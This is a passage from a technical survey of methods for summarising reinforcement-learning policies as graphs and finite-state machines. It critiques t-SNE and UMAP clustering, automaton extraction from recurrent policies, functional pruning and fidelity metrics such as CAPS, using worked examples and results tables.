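PCA breaks this exact equivalence, and Zahavy and colleagues applied it before t-SNE. But Bergam and colleagues found that data with very different degrees of clustering still produced similar maps after PCA. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found that t-SNE can also fail to show clusters in well-clustered data. Maps that scored better on t-SNE's own objective sometimes showed the clusters less well, so keeping the best-scoring of several maps is not a reliable solution.

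The sizes of clusters and the distances between them are even less dependable. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they looked about the same size in the plot. They also ran it on three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The clusters looked equally spaced at low perplexities, but a perplexity of 50 showed their arrangement well. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed it well.

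These distortions affect Zahavy and colleagues' method because K-means measures distance on the map. The method also calculates inertia there, so a cluster with low inertia is compact on the map but may not be compact in the network's activations. Because t-SNE expands dense regions, situations the agent visits often probably take up more of the map and receive more clusters than rare ones. Zahavy and colleagues tried clustering the activations without t-SNE, but they kept the map because it was fast and gave good-looking results.

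The drawing can also mislead. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, an early version of the automatic method, placed each node at the average map position of its states. This made the graph clearer, but it also makes it easy to mistake nearby nodes for similar behaviours. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly read distances between clusters this way, even on maps that do not preserve those distances. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, 75 of which used t-SNE. They conclude that t-SNE is suitable for identifying clusters but not for comparing their distances or densities.

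t-SNE may also hide rare states. Bergam and colleagues proved that, however extreme a point is in the data, a finished t-SNE map can place it no farther from the rest than about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50 cases of fraud, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent cases with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. Jeon and colleagues, however, count finding outliers among t-SNE's strengths, based on a user study. The fraud example is still a reason for caution with an agent's recordings, because a rare, dangerous state could be far from all other states in the network and still appear inside an ordinary cluster on the map.

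Different runs of t-SNE can also give different maps. Wattenberg and colleagues ran it five times at each setting on points along a knotted loop. At a perplexity of 2, three of the five maps broke the loop in different ways, while at 50 all five looked the same apart from rotation or reflection. Their simple two-cluster examples were also stable across runs. Researchers can test for this by repeating the whole procedure and checking whether the same states end up together.

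### Building the clusters into the agent

In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) raised a further objection to the Atari results. Scenes in those games barely change, so states may have clustered because they looked alike, regardless of what the network had learned. Zhang and colleagues therefore used Procgen, whose games generate a new level for each run.

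They replaced t-SNE with a small network that turns each embedding into two coordinates, and trained it together with the agent. They then grouped the states into eight clusters by assigning each state to the nearest of eight learned points. When they halved the number of states or changed the random seed, the t-SNE map changed drastically but the learned map did not. This stability is partly automatic, since a trained network gives the same output for the same input. The test does not show whether training a second agent would produce the same eight clusters.

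The results suggest that the clusters depended on more than appearance. In Ninja, a jumping game, the average pixel distance between a state and its cluster's mean image was 142 for the trained network and 88 for an untrained one, so the trained network grouped scenes that looked less alike. In Jumper, the two distances were much closer, at 110 and 105.

The eight groups that Zhang and colleagues found are partly a product of their method. The added training objective makes clusters denser, and the agent receives its current cluster as an input. The t-SNE map of an ordinary agent, trained without the extra network, had no clear clusters. The eight groups may describe the modified agent well, but they are weak evidence about an agent trained in the usual way, so they give little support to Zhang and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning naturally groups states by meaning.

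Training can also define similarity as closeness in time. In *Contrastive Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) trained embeddings so that states a few steps apart in a recording would be close together. They wanted abstractions to speed up learning, not to explain behaviour. In a maze, the embeddings formed clear clusters when they drew the time gap between paired states from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak, but not when they used a bell curve. A single number then controlled how coarse the grouping was, from one group for everything to separate groups for individual states. An explanation based on this measure could easily merge the moments just before and after a decision, since they are close in time even when the agent's behaviour changes completely.

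### Testing what a cluster means

People usually label a cluster by looking at examples or at the average of its images. Ben Zrihem and colleagues noticed that this worked best for clusters with one main exit. The average image of one such cluster in Breakout clearly showed the agent digging the left tunnel. Two clusters with more exits had confusing average images and no well-defined skill, which may mean that each contained several situations.

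A clear label can also be wrong. In Jumper, the player searches a cave for a carrot, guided by a radar and a distance bar. Zhang and colleagues described one cluster as "touching the carrot below", then noticed that it contained a state with no visible carrot. When they removed the carrot from the image of another state, that state stayed in the cluster. Apparently the radar and the distance bar determined which states belonged there. They tested only one edited image, but a recording of the corridor agent could not provide this kind of evidence about whether the ball caused the turn.

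In Ninja, the researchers described one cluster as the agent moving to the right edge of the scene and touching the mushroom there, which earns points. But the same cluster also included a failure. In one run, the agent reached a wall on the right with no mushroom in view and walked back and forth on the ledge for a long time, and all of that pacing fell in this cluster. A policy graph would therefore represent a successful finish and an agent stuck at a wall with the same node, labelled as the success. The researchers' description of another of the eight clusters gave it two meanings.

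Zhang and colleagues asked 15 people to watch clips from the clusters, each judging two of three games. Average agreement that the clips matched the given description was between 4.16 and 4.36 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the researchers had already written the descriptions, so this agreement does not show that the raters would have arrived at them themselves. The ratings also would not reveal a mistake like the carrot, because a description can match nearly every clip without naming the feature that the network uses.

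Changing the agent is another way to test a cluster. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) clustered the embeddings of an agent that drives an underpowered car up a hill. In some runs, the agent switched between clusters in a way that suggested it had learned part of the environment incorrectly. The researchers altered the policy in those regions and report that the results supported their suspicion. Such an experiment is stronger evidence than a plausible label because it tests a prediction about behaviour.

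### Robot embeddings and the choice of similarity

Bauer and colleagues (2026) compared several embeddings within the same graph-building method. By default, Behavior Graphs uses the output of the robot's observation encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images and other readings. The encoder comes before the part that chooses movements, so its output probably describes what the robot observes more directly than what it does. The method compresses the averaged embeddings with UMAP, which, like t-SNE, mainly preserves close neighbours. It then clusters them with K-means.

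The method colours each node by the success rate of the runs that pass through it. This rate comes from counting whole runs, so it does not rely on the Markov assumption. The method estimates the frequency of a complete path by multiplying the probabilities on its arrows, which does rely on that assumption. Readers can check a caption or path by clicking on a node or arrow to play the recordings behind it.

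No one has a correct policy graph for a real robot, so Bauer and colleagues instead compared similarity measures using *subtask segmentation*, which means dividing a recording into the stages of the task. They treated each opening or closing of the gripper as a boundary between stages and checked whether the cluster changed at the same times. A predicted segment counted as correct if its overlap with a true segment was at least 75% of the time that the two covered together. For a true segment from second 10 to second 20, a prediction from 11 to 21 passes, with 9 seconds of overlap out of 11, but one from 12 to 22 fails, with 8 out of 12.

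The F1 score combines the share of predicted segments that are correct with the share of true segments found, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three datasets, one each for the real-world tasks of setting a table, preparing a tray and cooking.

| Similarity based on | No reduction | PCA | UMAP | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The policy's own embeddings | 0.264 ± 0.108 | 0.254 ± 0.121 | 0.160 ± 0.031 | 0.226 ± 0.086 |
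| Joint and gripper readings | 0.093 ± 0.075 | 0.120 ± 0.121 | 0.182 ± 0.022 | 0.132 ± 0.072 |
| General image features (DINOv3) | 0.088 ± 0.030 | 0.082 ± 0.023 | 0.169 ± 0.086 | 0.113 ± 0.019 |

The researchers used DINOv3, an image network, without training it on the robot's tasks. On average, the policy's own embeddings did best, beating the robot's joint and gripper readings even though the gripper defined the correct boundaries. This supports the idea that a network's embeddings contain information about the task that the robot's raw readings show less directly.

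The evidence is limited, however. It comes from only three datasets, and the gap of 0.094 between the top two averages is about as large as their standard deviations. The ranking also depends on the dimensionality reduction method. Under UMAP, which Bauer and colleagues use in their other experiments, the policy's embeddings scored lowest of the three, although the differences are too small to show that the ranking reverses. All the scores are low, and even the best combination is far from recovering most of the segments.

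The substitute task may also penalise useful distinctions. To prepare the tray, the robot first slides it out without grasping it, so the gripper may not mark where that stage ends. A graph that gave the slide its own node could therefore lose points. A graph could also lose points for separating a careful approach from a clumsy one within a single stage, a distinction that someone investigating failures would want.

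Bauer and colleagues also used the clusters to estimate how far a robot had progressed through its task. Across 43 datasets, the average rank correlation between estimated progress and the true order of events was 0.945, compared with 0.769 for a small network trained on the same embeddings. The final estimates distinguished successful runs from failures less well. They scored 0.802 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, about the same as the small network's 0.804, and only 0.595 on a group of simulated tasks called MimicGen. Clusters can therefore follow the stages of a task closely while merging good and bad ways of carrying them out.

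Bauer and colleagues found the UMAP graphs of the policy's embeddings easiest to read, but UMAP had a worse segmentation score (0.160) than no reduction (0.264). This does not prove that readable graphs are less faithful, since readability was the researchers' own impression and segmentation is only a rough proxy for faithfulness. But in preliminary experiments, Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP, like t-SNE, could produce similar maps from strongly clustered and barely clustered data. Some of the clear separation that makes a UMAP graph readable may therefore come from UMAP itself. Bauer and colleagues also used UMAP for the graphs in their user study, so people's preference for those graphs is not evidence that UMAP describes the robot best.

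## Recurrent policies: when an exact merge hides the decisions

The Atari networks of 2016 chose each move from a few recent frames. Other agents have to remember more. A lawnmower that works in strips turns left at one hedge and right at the next, and the two hedges may look the same. A *recurrent policy* handles this with a memory, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. If f_t stands for the features that the network extracts from its observation at step t, and h_t for its memory, then

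$$h_t = \delta(h_{t-1}, f_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t)$$

The observation affects the action only by changing the memory. Two memories are therefore interchangeable if the agent would respond in the same way to every sequence of future observations. Merging interchangeable memories resembles bisimulation, with the agent's actions in place of rewards. It requires neither predicates nor a distance between embeddings.

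### From a network to a Moore machine

A *Moore machine* is a finite version of the same arrangement. Each state has one action, and a table gives the next state for every pair of current state and observation. (In a *Mealy machine*, the action also depends on the observation.) Drawn as a graph, a Moore machine is a policy graph whose arrows also show what the agent observed.

The idea of finding such machines inside networks is old. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Giles and colleagues proposed clustering a recurrent network's memories into the states of an automaton in 1991, and early attempts worked very well on artificial languages. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, applied the idea to game-playing agents. Their method has five steps:

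1. Run the trained policy and record its memories and observation features.
2. Train two *quantised bottleneck networks*, one on the memories and one on the features. Each is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. Here every unit in the middle layer must round its value to −1, 0 or 1, which turns the input into a discrete code.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the policy, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through the codes. If the score falls, train the combined network to reproduce the original's action probabilities.
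4. Run the combined network and record every transition from one memory code to the next, with the observation code that led to it.
5. Minimise the resulting machine by merging states with equivalent behaviour, then merge observations that always have the same effect.

With 64 units, the memory could take 3⁶⁴ codes, or about 3 × 10³⁰. In one run on the game Pong, the agent used only 380 of them, and minimisation reduced these to four. The four-state machine still earned 21 points, the maximum. Koul and colleagues also tested the method on small artificial tasks with known solutions, and it recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 trials.

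However, the rounding in step 2 is approximate, and it can lose behaviour that even an exact merge cannot later restore. In Breakout, the agent must press the fire button after clearing the first board. The combined network never did so, and it scored at most 423, compared with 773 for the original. Koul and colleagues attribute the loss to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the game.

### A machine minimised by hand

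Suppose the strip-mowing robot works on two lawns, front (F) and back (B), joined by a gate, and its network has learned a separate set of memories for each lawn.

| State | Action | Next state if clear | If hedge | If gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Forward | F1 | F2 | B1 |
| F2 | Left | F3 | F3 | F3 |
| F3 | Forward | F3 | F4 | B3 |
| F4 | Right | F1 | F1 | F1 |
| B1 | Forward | B1 | B2 | F1 |
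| B2 | Left | B3 | B3 | B3 |
| B3 | Forward | B3 | B4 | F3 |
| B4 | Right | B1 | B1 | B1 |

Partition refinement also minimises this machine, starting with the states grouped by action: {F1, F3, B1, B3}, {F2, B2} and {F4, B4}. In the "forward" group, a hedge leads F1 and B1 to a left turn but F3 and B3 to a right turn, so the group splits into {F1, B1} and {F3, B3}. Every group is now stable, so four states remain.

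The observations merge too. In the smaller machine, "gate" and "clear" always lead to the same group, so they become one observation. The mower responds to every sequence of observations exactly as before, but the graph no longer shows the gate or which lawn the mower is on. It therefore can't help explain why only the back lawn has damaged flowerbeds.

### Blank entries in the table

The mower's table is complete, but a table built from recordings has gaps. Koul and colleagues enter only the transitions that occurred, then minimise the table with Paull and Unger's 1959 algorithm for incompletely specified machines. This algorithm can fill a gap with any entry that makes a merge possible.

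Suppose a recurrent network produced the earlier corridor run of four steps right to the ball and four steps left. All eight observations differ, since each combines a cell with the presence or absence of the ball, and the network's memory has a new code after each one. Every row of the table therefore has at most one entry. The four "right" states don't conflict with one another, so they merge, and so do the four "left" states. In the resulting machine, any observation without the ball leads to "right" and any observation with it leads to "left". The agent appears to watch for the ball and to need no memory, but the earlier step counter would produce the same table and the same machine.

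Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) point out in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* that minimising a complete machine preserves its response to all inputs, while merging states based on a sample preserves its response only to that sample. They therefore merge two states only if the network's memory vectors for them also point in nearly the same direction. Under this rule, the corridor agent's four "right" states would stay separate if their vectors pointed in sufficiently different directions.

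### What the small Atari machines concealed

Koul and colleagues found that each observation in the minimised Pong machine led to the same next state, whatever state the machine was in. They concluded that the agent reacted to what it saw and did not use its memory. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, revisited the method and examined the machines before minimisation. They tried two sizes of quantiser for each game. With the smaller one, the Pong machine had 383 states, and its course never depended on the observation. The agent could have been playing a fixed sequence of moves from memory, which is nearly the opposite of the earlier conclusion.

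Minimisation reduced those 383 states to three, and in all three the next state depended on the observation. The Boxing machine changed in the same way, from 1,274 states with no branches to 19 states that all branched. The blanks probably explain this. When hundreds of moments share a state, the machine needs the observations to track its place in the sequence, so they work as time stamps.

The Bowling results support this explanation. In the 2018 experiments, the quantiser gave every Bowling frame the same code, so the observations could not serve as time stamps. The minimised machine kept 24 or 33 states and showed a fixed opening followed by a repeating loop. In 2021, the larger quantiser produced 552 observation codes for Bowling, and minimisation reduced 630 states to four, with no visible loop. Minimisation can reveal a fixed sequence or hide it, depending on how finely the observations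 are coded.

Danesh and colleagues also could not work out what role some of the merged states played. One node of the minimised Ms. Pac-Man machine included a frame from early in the game, with food everywhere, and another from near the end, with little left. It also included a frame with no ghost threatening the player and one with a ghost very close. A single Boxing node covered hitting the opponent, being hit, and standing apart. A merge can preserve a policy's input-output behaviour exactly and still be unreadable, because its similarity measure does not reflect what the states mean to people.

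### Keeping the decision points

Danesh and colleagues proposed leaving the machine unminimised and simplifying only the drawing. They replace each unbranched run of states with a single dotted arrow that shows its length. They also unroll loops that the agent passes through only once, combine parallel arrows between the same two states, and shorten the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. This leaves the *decision points*, the states from which the agent's future depends on what it observes.

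With the larger quantiser, the 384 Pong states had two decision points (although the accompanying discussion describes only one), and the 630 Bowling states had five. To see what the Pong agent was responding to, the researchers compared frames that led to different branches and calculated which pixels accounted for the difference. The ball and the tips of the paddles stood out. The ball starts from a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the agent was entering a different loop of moves for each rather than tracking the ball to aim.

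*Functional pruning* tests whether such a branch matters:

1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch at a decision point.
2. Remove the least used branch. Whenever the machine would have taken it, send it down the most used one.
3. Measure the score. If it has not fallen by more than a set tolerance, remove the branch permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat with the next least used branch, and then at the other decision points.

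The table gives the results for the larger quantiser.

| Task | Recorded states | States after minimisation | Decision points recorded | Decision points after pruning | Score before and after pruning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong | 384 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 21, 21 |
| Bowling | 630 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 60, 60 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 100, 100 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 404, 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 9 | 34 | 0 | 3,060, 3,080 |
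| Seaquest | 2,244 | 17 | 18 | 0 | 2,580, 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 11 | 35 | 0 | 1,820, 1,820 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 19 | 249 | 230 | 204.9, 197.3 |

In all seven Atari games, pruning removed every branch that depended on an observation, and no score fell. Each pruned machine plays a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what is on the screen. The results were the same with the smaller quantiser and for a second set of agents trained with a different algorithm, R2D2.

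In Lunar Lander, by contrast, 230 of the 249 decision points remained after pruning, or 184 of 195 with the smaller quantiser. The agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft in runs that vary by chance, and it clearly needed its observations. At the first decision point, for example, it chose an engine according to its horizontal and vertical speed. But a graph this large is hard to understand, and Danesh and colleagues could not describe the whole policy concisely.

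The method worked best on simpler tasks. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, two decision points remained after pruning, one for pushing left and one for pushing right. The agent mainly switched from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity became positive, which is an intuitive way to slow the pole down.

The Lunar Lander scores are also a reason to doubt that minimisation was exact there. The minimised machine scored 147, compared with 204.9 before minimisation. With the smaller quantiser, it scored 165, compared with 180.4 before. Two machines that respond identically to every observation should earn the same score, apart from chance. In a deterministic game, the agent meets only the situations in the recording, so how the algorithm filled the blanks for other situations makes no difference. In Lunar Lander, the spacecraft starts differently each time and will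 soon reach one of those other situations.

### What equal scores leave open

Pruning preserves the score but not necessarily the behaviour. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that the branches it removes may contain different actions, so a pruned machine is poor evidence of what the original agent does. In the earlier example, a mower stops for hedgehogs. If its score counts only square metres mown, removing the stop doesn't lower it. Pruning would test that branch early because the stop is rare, and the pruned graph would then omit the behaviour the neighbours care about most.

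The Atari result also depends on the games being deterministic. Because the same moves always lead to the same game, any successful run can be replayed without observing the screen, so a fixed sequence of moves that scores well always exists. Danesh and colleagues reply that a network need not have learned such a sequence and might have been expected to learn something more general. This is fair, because pruning used only sequences already present in the network's own machine. But the result shows only that the observations were unnecessary in these games. The agents could still have used them, and the unpruned Pong agent did respond to the ball's position, if only to tell odd rounds from even ones.

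When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, the method stopped giving readable graphs. The sequences of codes from different games overlapped a little, but most of their states appeared in only one game. The researchers suggest that either the quantisation and drawing steps are inadequate or the agents store many separate sequences and follow whichever best fits the situation. If the agents do store separate sequences, a short and faithful graph may not exist.

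Their criticism of minimised machines is stronger than their case for the alternative. Anyone can see that the merged frames are unlike each other, but the claim that decision points are easier to understand rests on the researchers' own attempts to interpret the graphs. For Boxing, the alternative replaces a tangled graph of 14 states with one long dotted line, which shows that the agent follows a fixed sequence but not why that sequence wins.

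### Machines extracted since 2025

Later methods produce very small machines, but the number of states is a poor guide to readability. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) criticises quantised bottlenecks because the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of units and the memory cannot change at random. The paper's replacement method lets the user choose the number of memory states, and three were usually enough. In a pursuit task called evade, the network succeeded with a probability of about 0.85 and its three-state controller with 0.84. A model checker calculated the controller's probability exactly, which is not possible for the network.

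That controller is a Mealy machine, so it chooses actions based on both its current node and the observation. With three nodes and about 158,000 observations, it needs action probabilities for up to 474,000 combinations. The controller is small enough to verify, but its complexity is now in the transitions rather than the nodes. On harder problems, where one controller has to work in many versions of an environment, controllers with three to ten nodes sometimes performed much worse than the network. In one such case, the performance returned when Hudák and colleagues replaced the discrete memory with a continuous one, so the limit on memory had caused the loss.

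Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, aim to build state machines that people can read. They cluster a robot's observations, train a recurrent network to summarise its history, and build a Mealy machine whose nodes are phases of the task. A language model names the phases from representative images. In a brick-stacking task, the machine keeps a decision point at the grasp, where the next phase depends on where the brick started. It also has a loop in which the robot retries a failed alignment.

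The researchers also built such a machine from the embeddings of an existing robot policy, FLOWER. The machine supplies only a rough action, and a second network corrects it. The combination completed a five-stage task in 96.8% of trials, compared with 90.6% for FLOWER. This improvement also means that the machine isn't an exact account of how FLOWER behaves.

An exact merge can produce meaningful states when researchers know the algorithm in advance. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers on step-by-step records of arithmetic and of simulated computers. To extract a machine, they joined memories that lay within a distance ε of each other, then merged groups until each observation led to only one next state. If the merges produced a contradiction, they halved ε and started again. They matched the machines' states to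 phases of the intended algorithms, and so proved that the machines carry out those algorithms on inputs of any length. The phases also give the states a meaning, which nobody could supply for the Atari agents.

Papazov and colleagues also show why recordings alone would not have been enough. They constructed a 14-state machine that reproduces every correct step for binary additions of up to three digits, the longest in the training data, but stops too early on longer ones. Their proofs cover the extracted machines and extend to the networks only if we assume that no further run would change the extracted graph.

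Recurrent networks can also merge states on their own during training. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained one to report whether it had received an odd or even number of ones. It first learned a separate state for each sequence in the training data, and then many of these states became identical. In all 103,460 pairs that merged, both states led to the same future outputs, as an exact merge requires. The network still kept redundant states. Minimisation reduced it to the smallest equivalent machine, which has only the two states the task needs, "odd so far" and "even so far", and in this case is also the easiest to understand.

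Transformers, the networks behind language models, fit this picture less well because they do not pass a single memory from step to step. van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging in a transformer's hidden layer, though they did find some in its attention pattern. Researchers can also build automata from a language-model agent's logs without looking inside the network, as in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026).

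Clusters found in a transformer's activations also need to be compared with those from an untrained transformer. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states, clustered their activations into four groups and compared the transitions between groups with the true ones. When the sequences gave strong clues to the hidden state, the error was 0.114, far below the 0.379 for shuffled labels. But an untrained transformer scored 0.120, so almost all of that structure came from the input and the architecture. With weaker clues, training reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.221. With the weakest clues, the clusters were no better than random labels, even though the network's predictions were close to the best possible.

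## Measurements of coarseness against faithfulness

Random labels and untrained networks provide a baseline that any useful grouping should beat. To choose between two groupings that both beat it, researchers need a score, and the scores in use can rank the resulting summaries differently.

### The scores and what they miss

Action fidelity depends only on how often the agent takes the most common action in each node. Suppose a mower turns left on 70% of its visits to a node, and a finer summary splits the node into equal halves where it turns left 90% and 50% of the time. The reader learns something new from the split, but "left" is still as good a guess as any in both halves, so fidelity stays at 70%.

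*Action entropy* does register the difference. It is the average number of bits it takes to record the agent's action when the reader already knows the node, and the split lowers it from 0.88 to 0.73. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues pair it with *next-state entropy*, which measures how uncertain the next node remains once the reader also knows the action. For group i, the two are

$$H_a(i) = -\sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid i)\log_2 \hat\pi(a \mid i)$$

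$$H_w(i) = -\sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid i)\sum_j \hat P(j \mid i,a)\log_2 \hat P(j \mid i,a)$$

and the score for the whole graph is the average over groups, weighted by visits.

The *likelihood of the next abstract state* is the probability that the graph assigns to the moves that occur. On the recording used to build the graph, it carries the same information as H_w, which is the average negative logarithm of that probability. On new runs, it can also reveal moves that the graph lacks. Both measures favour coarse summaries, since a graph with one node predicts the next node with certainty.

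Zahavy and colleagues used *value error* as one of their criteria for choosing among clusterings. It cannot detect a merge of states that have equal values but different actions, as with the delivery robot's letters and parcels. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also measure a *reward gap*, the difference in reward between the original agent and a surrogate that uses the graph to act.

The usual measure of coarseness is the number of nodes. It leaves out the number of arrows, the length of the labels and the complexity of any rule inside a node.

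### One agent on which the scores disagree

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use an imaginary traffic-light agent to show that a worse summary can have a lower action entropy. The light is red on 50% of steps, yellow on 45% and green on 5%, regardless of what happened before. The agent goes up on green, which earns a point, and left on yellow. On red, where going up loses a point, it chooses at random among left, down and right.

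One summary gives green its own node and merges red with yellow. In the merged node, the agent goes left 65% of the time and down or right 17.5% of the time each. The entropy of its action is 1.29 bits in that node, which covers 95% of steps, and the average over all steps is 1.22 bits. Another summary gives red its own node and merges yellow with green. The entropy is then 1.58 bits in the red node and 0.47 in the merged node, with an average of 1.03.

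| Score | Green separate | Red separate | All merged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of nodes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Action entropy (bits) | 1.22 | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| Next-state entropy (bits) | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Action fidelity | 67% | 62% | 62% |
| Average value error (points) | 0 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| Surrogate's share of the agent's reward | 100% | 10% | −45% |

The summary with red separate has the lowest action entropy, but a surrogate that samples its actions from that summary goes up on only one green light in ten. Green is so rare that hiding it adds little to the average. Adding the two entropies doesn't solve the problem, because the best summary and the single node both total 1.51 bits. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report action entropies of 0.89 and 0.71, apparently because they used natural logarithms and left out one weight, but the ranking is the same.

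The agent's random choice on red accounts for 0.79 bits of this entropy in every column, and no grouping can remove it. A summary with high action entropy may therefore be an accurate description of a random agent.

Weighting every node equally, regardless of how often the agent visits it, gives a mean entropy of 0.64 bits with green separate and 1.03 bits with red separate, which ranks the better summary first. But equal weights also have a drawback, because splitting a predictable node lowers the mean without telling the reader anything new about the agent's actions. For example, if a graph has one node where the agent always takes the same action and another where it takes two actions equally often, the mean entropy is 0.5 bits. Splitting the first node in two lowers the mean to 0.33 bits.

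### CAPS and its adjustable tree

*CAPS*, short for Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022), uses such an equally weighted average to decide how coarse a policy graph should be. It needs fewer than 500 recorded steps, which it groups with an algorithm called CLTree. CLTree scatters artificial points evenly over the range of the data, then grows a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no cuts, to separate the real points from the artificial ones. If a mower stays within three metres of either end of a ten-metre strip, only artificial points fall in the middle, so the tree cuts at three and seven metres.

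States that lie close together don't always share an action or a value, so McCalmone and colleagues add both to the features of each point. If the tree splits on the action, measuring fidelity becomes partly circular, as it did when the corridor summary merged states by action.

The reader can make the graph coarser by moving up the tree. Suppose the mower heads for the dock in all 30 steps of one group and keeps mowing in all 10 steps of another group with the same parent. One level up, the two groups form a single node with action frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25, and any arrow between them becomes an arrow from the node to itself. McCalmone and colleagues draw the same agent with trees of height four and five, which allow at most 16 and 32 groups if every cut has two branches. Each level subdivides the one above, so moving down cannot lower action fidelity on the same recording.

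For readers who don't want to choose, CAPS picks the height whose n groups make this total smallest:

$$\frac1n\sum_c \big(V(c)-\hat V(c)\big)^2 \;+\; \frac1n\sum_c H_a(c) \;+\; \alpha n$$

V(c) is the average of the agent's value estimates in group c, and α is the charge for each extra group. The graph's own estimate is

$$\hat V(c) = \gamma\sum_{c'}\hat P(c' \mid c)\,V(c')$$

This estimate omits the reward earned on leaving the group, so it can make an exact graph look worse than a crude one. In the five-cell corridor, where each step has a reward of −1 and γ is 1, giving every decision its own node makes each estimate wrong by exactly one point, so the value error is 1. With all eight decisions in a single node, V is −4.5, the estimate is −3.94, and the value error is only 0.32.

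The entropy term partly compensates for this. The corridor totals are 1.32 + α for one node, 0.70 + 2α for the two action nodes and 1 + 8α for eight nodes, so CAPS would choose two nodes over one if α is below 0.62. Restoring the missing reward changes the two-node total to 0.07 + 2α and the eight-node total to 8α. CAPS would then select the eight-node graph, which summarises nothing, if α is below about 0.012.

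Changing the unit of reward can also change the chosen graph. Multiplying every reward by ten may leave the agent's behaviour the same, but it multiplies the squared value error by a hundred and doesn't change the entropy. The unit of reward therefore acts as a second weight in the formula, between value and action, which nobody sets explicitly.

In McCalmone and colleagues' analysis, larger graphs had lower value error and lower action entropy. They report an "inflection point" after which the gain in accuracy no longer justified the extra nodes, and CAPS returns the graph of that size. But that size is optimal only for the chosen α, since a higher penalty per node favours a smaller graph.

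### CAPS's fidelity on five tasks

To measure fidelity, McCalmone and colleagues simulated about 2,000 steps in each of five environments and averaged the results over ten graphs per method. They compared CAPS with the methods of Topin and Veloso and of Zahavy and colleagues. CAPS had similar or higher fidelity in every environment except a gridworld, where Topin and Veloso's method did better. CAPS's fidelity was also similar for agents trained with two algorithms, one that produces a stochastic policy and one that produces a deterministic policy.

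The two papers name different environments as the exception. The 2022 paper names Gridworld, although the only grid in its list of environments is Cliffworld, where the agent walks along the edge of a cliff. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, lists both grids and names Cliffworld. Both papers explain the exception by saying that the agent behaves so regularly there that Topin and Veloso's method can, in effect, memorise the action for each state.

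A method that memorises states should do well on fidelity, and CAPS penalises the nodes that memorising requires. The comparison apparently didn't give the methods equal numbers of nodes, so it doesn't show which method forms better groups of a given size. The gridworld result shows that a small penalty on nodes can help more than a clever similarity measure when an agent repeats a short route.

### Labels that cover opposites

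CAPS groups states first, then labels each group using predicates that a user supplies. A group's label includes a predicate if it is true in more than a chosen share, β, of the group's states. The user also lists which predicates exclude each other, such as "moving left" and "moving right", and CAPS joins those with "or". It joins other pairs with "and" if they are strongly correlated and with "or" otherwise.

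For an agent that balances a pole on a cart, one node's label begins "Pole is standing up and cart is either moving left or right", and the rest describes the cart as either on the left or in the middle. Hayes and Shah's method produced no explanation for the same node. McCalmone and colleagues suspect this is because the method requires predicates to hold in every state, so one contrary state can rule a predicate out.

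The threshold avoids empty labels, but the labels can still be uninformative. Suppose the cart is moving left in 45 of a node's 100 states, moving right in 40 and still in 15. With β = 0.3, the label is "moving left or right", which omits the still states and doesn't help a reader predict what the agent will do. With β = 0.5, neither direction reaches the threshold, so the label doesn't mention movement. A label with two directions and two positions also allows four combinations, even if only two occurred, such as moving left on the left and moving right in the middle.

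None of this affects fidelity, because CAPS groups states without using the labels. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage over methods that cluster hand-made features, since a poor list of predicates can't make the groups worse. But a high fidelity score therefore doesn't show whether a person could use the graph, which requires matching a situation to a label. McCalmone and colleagues tested that separately with a user study.

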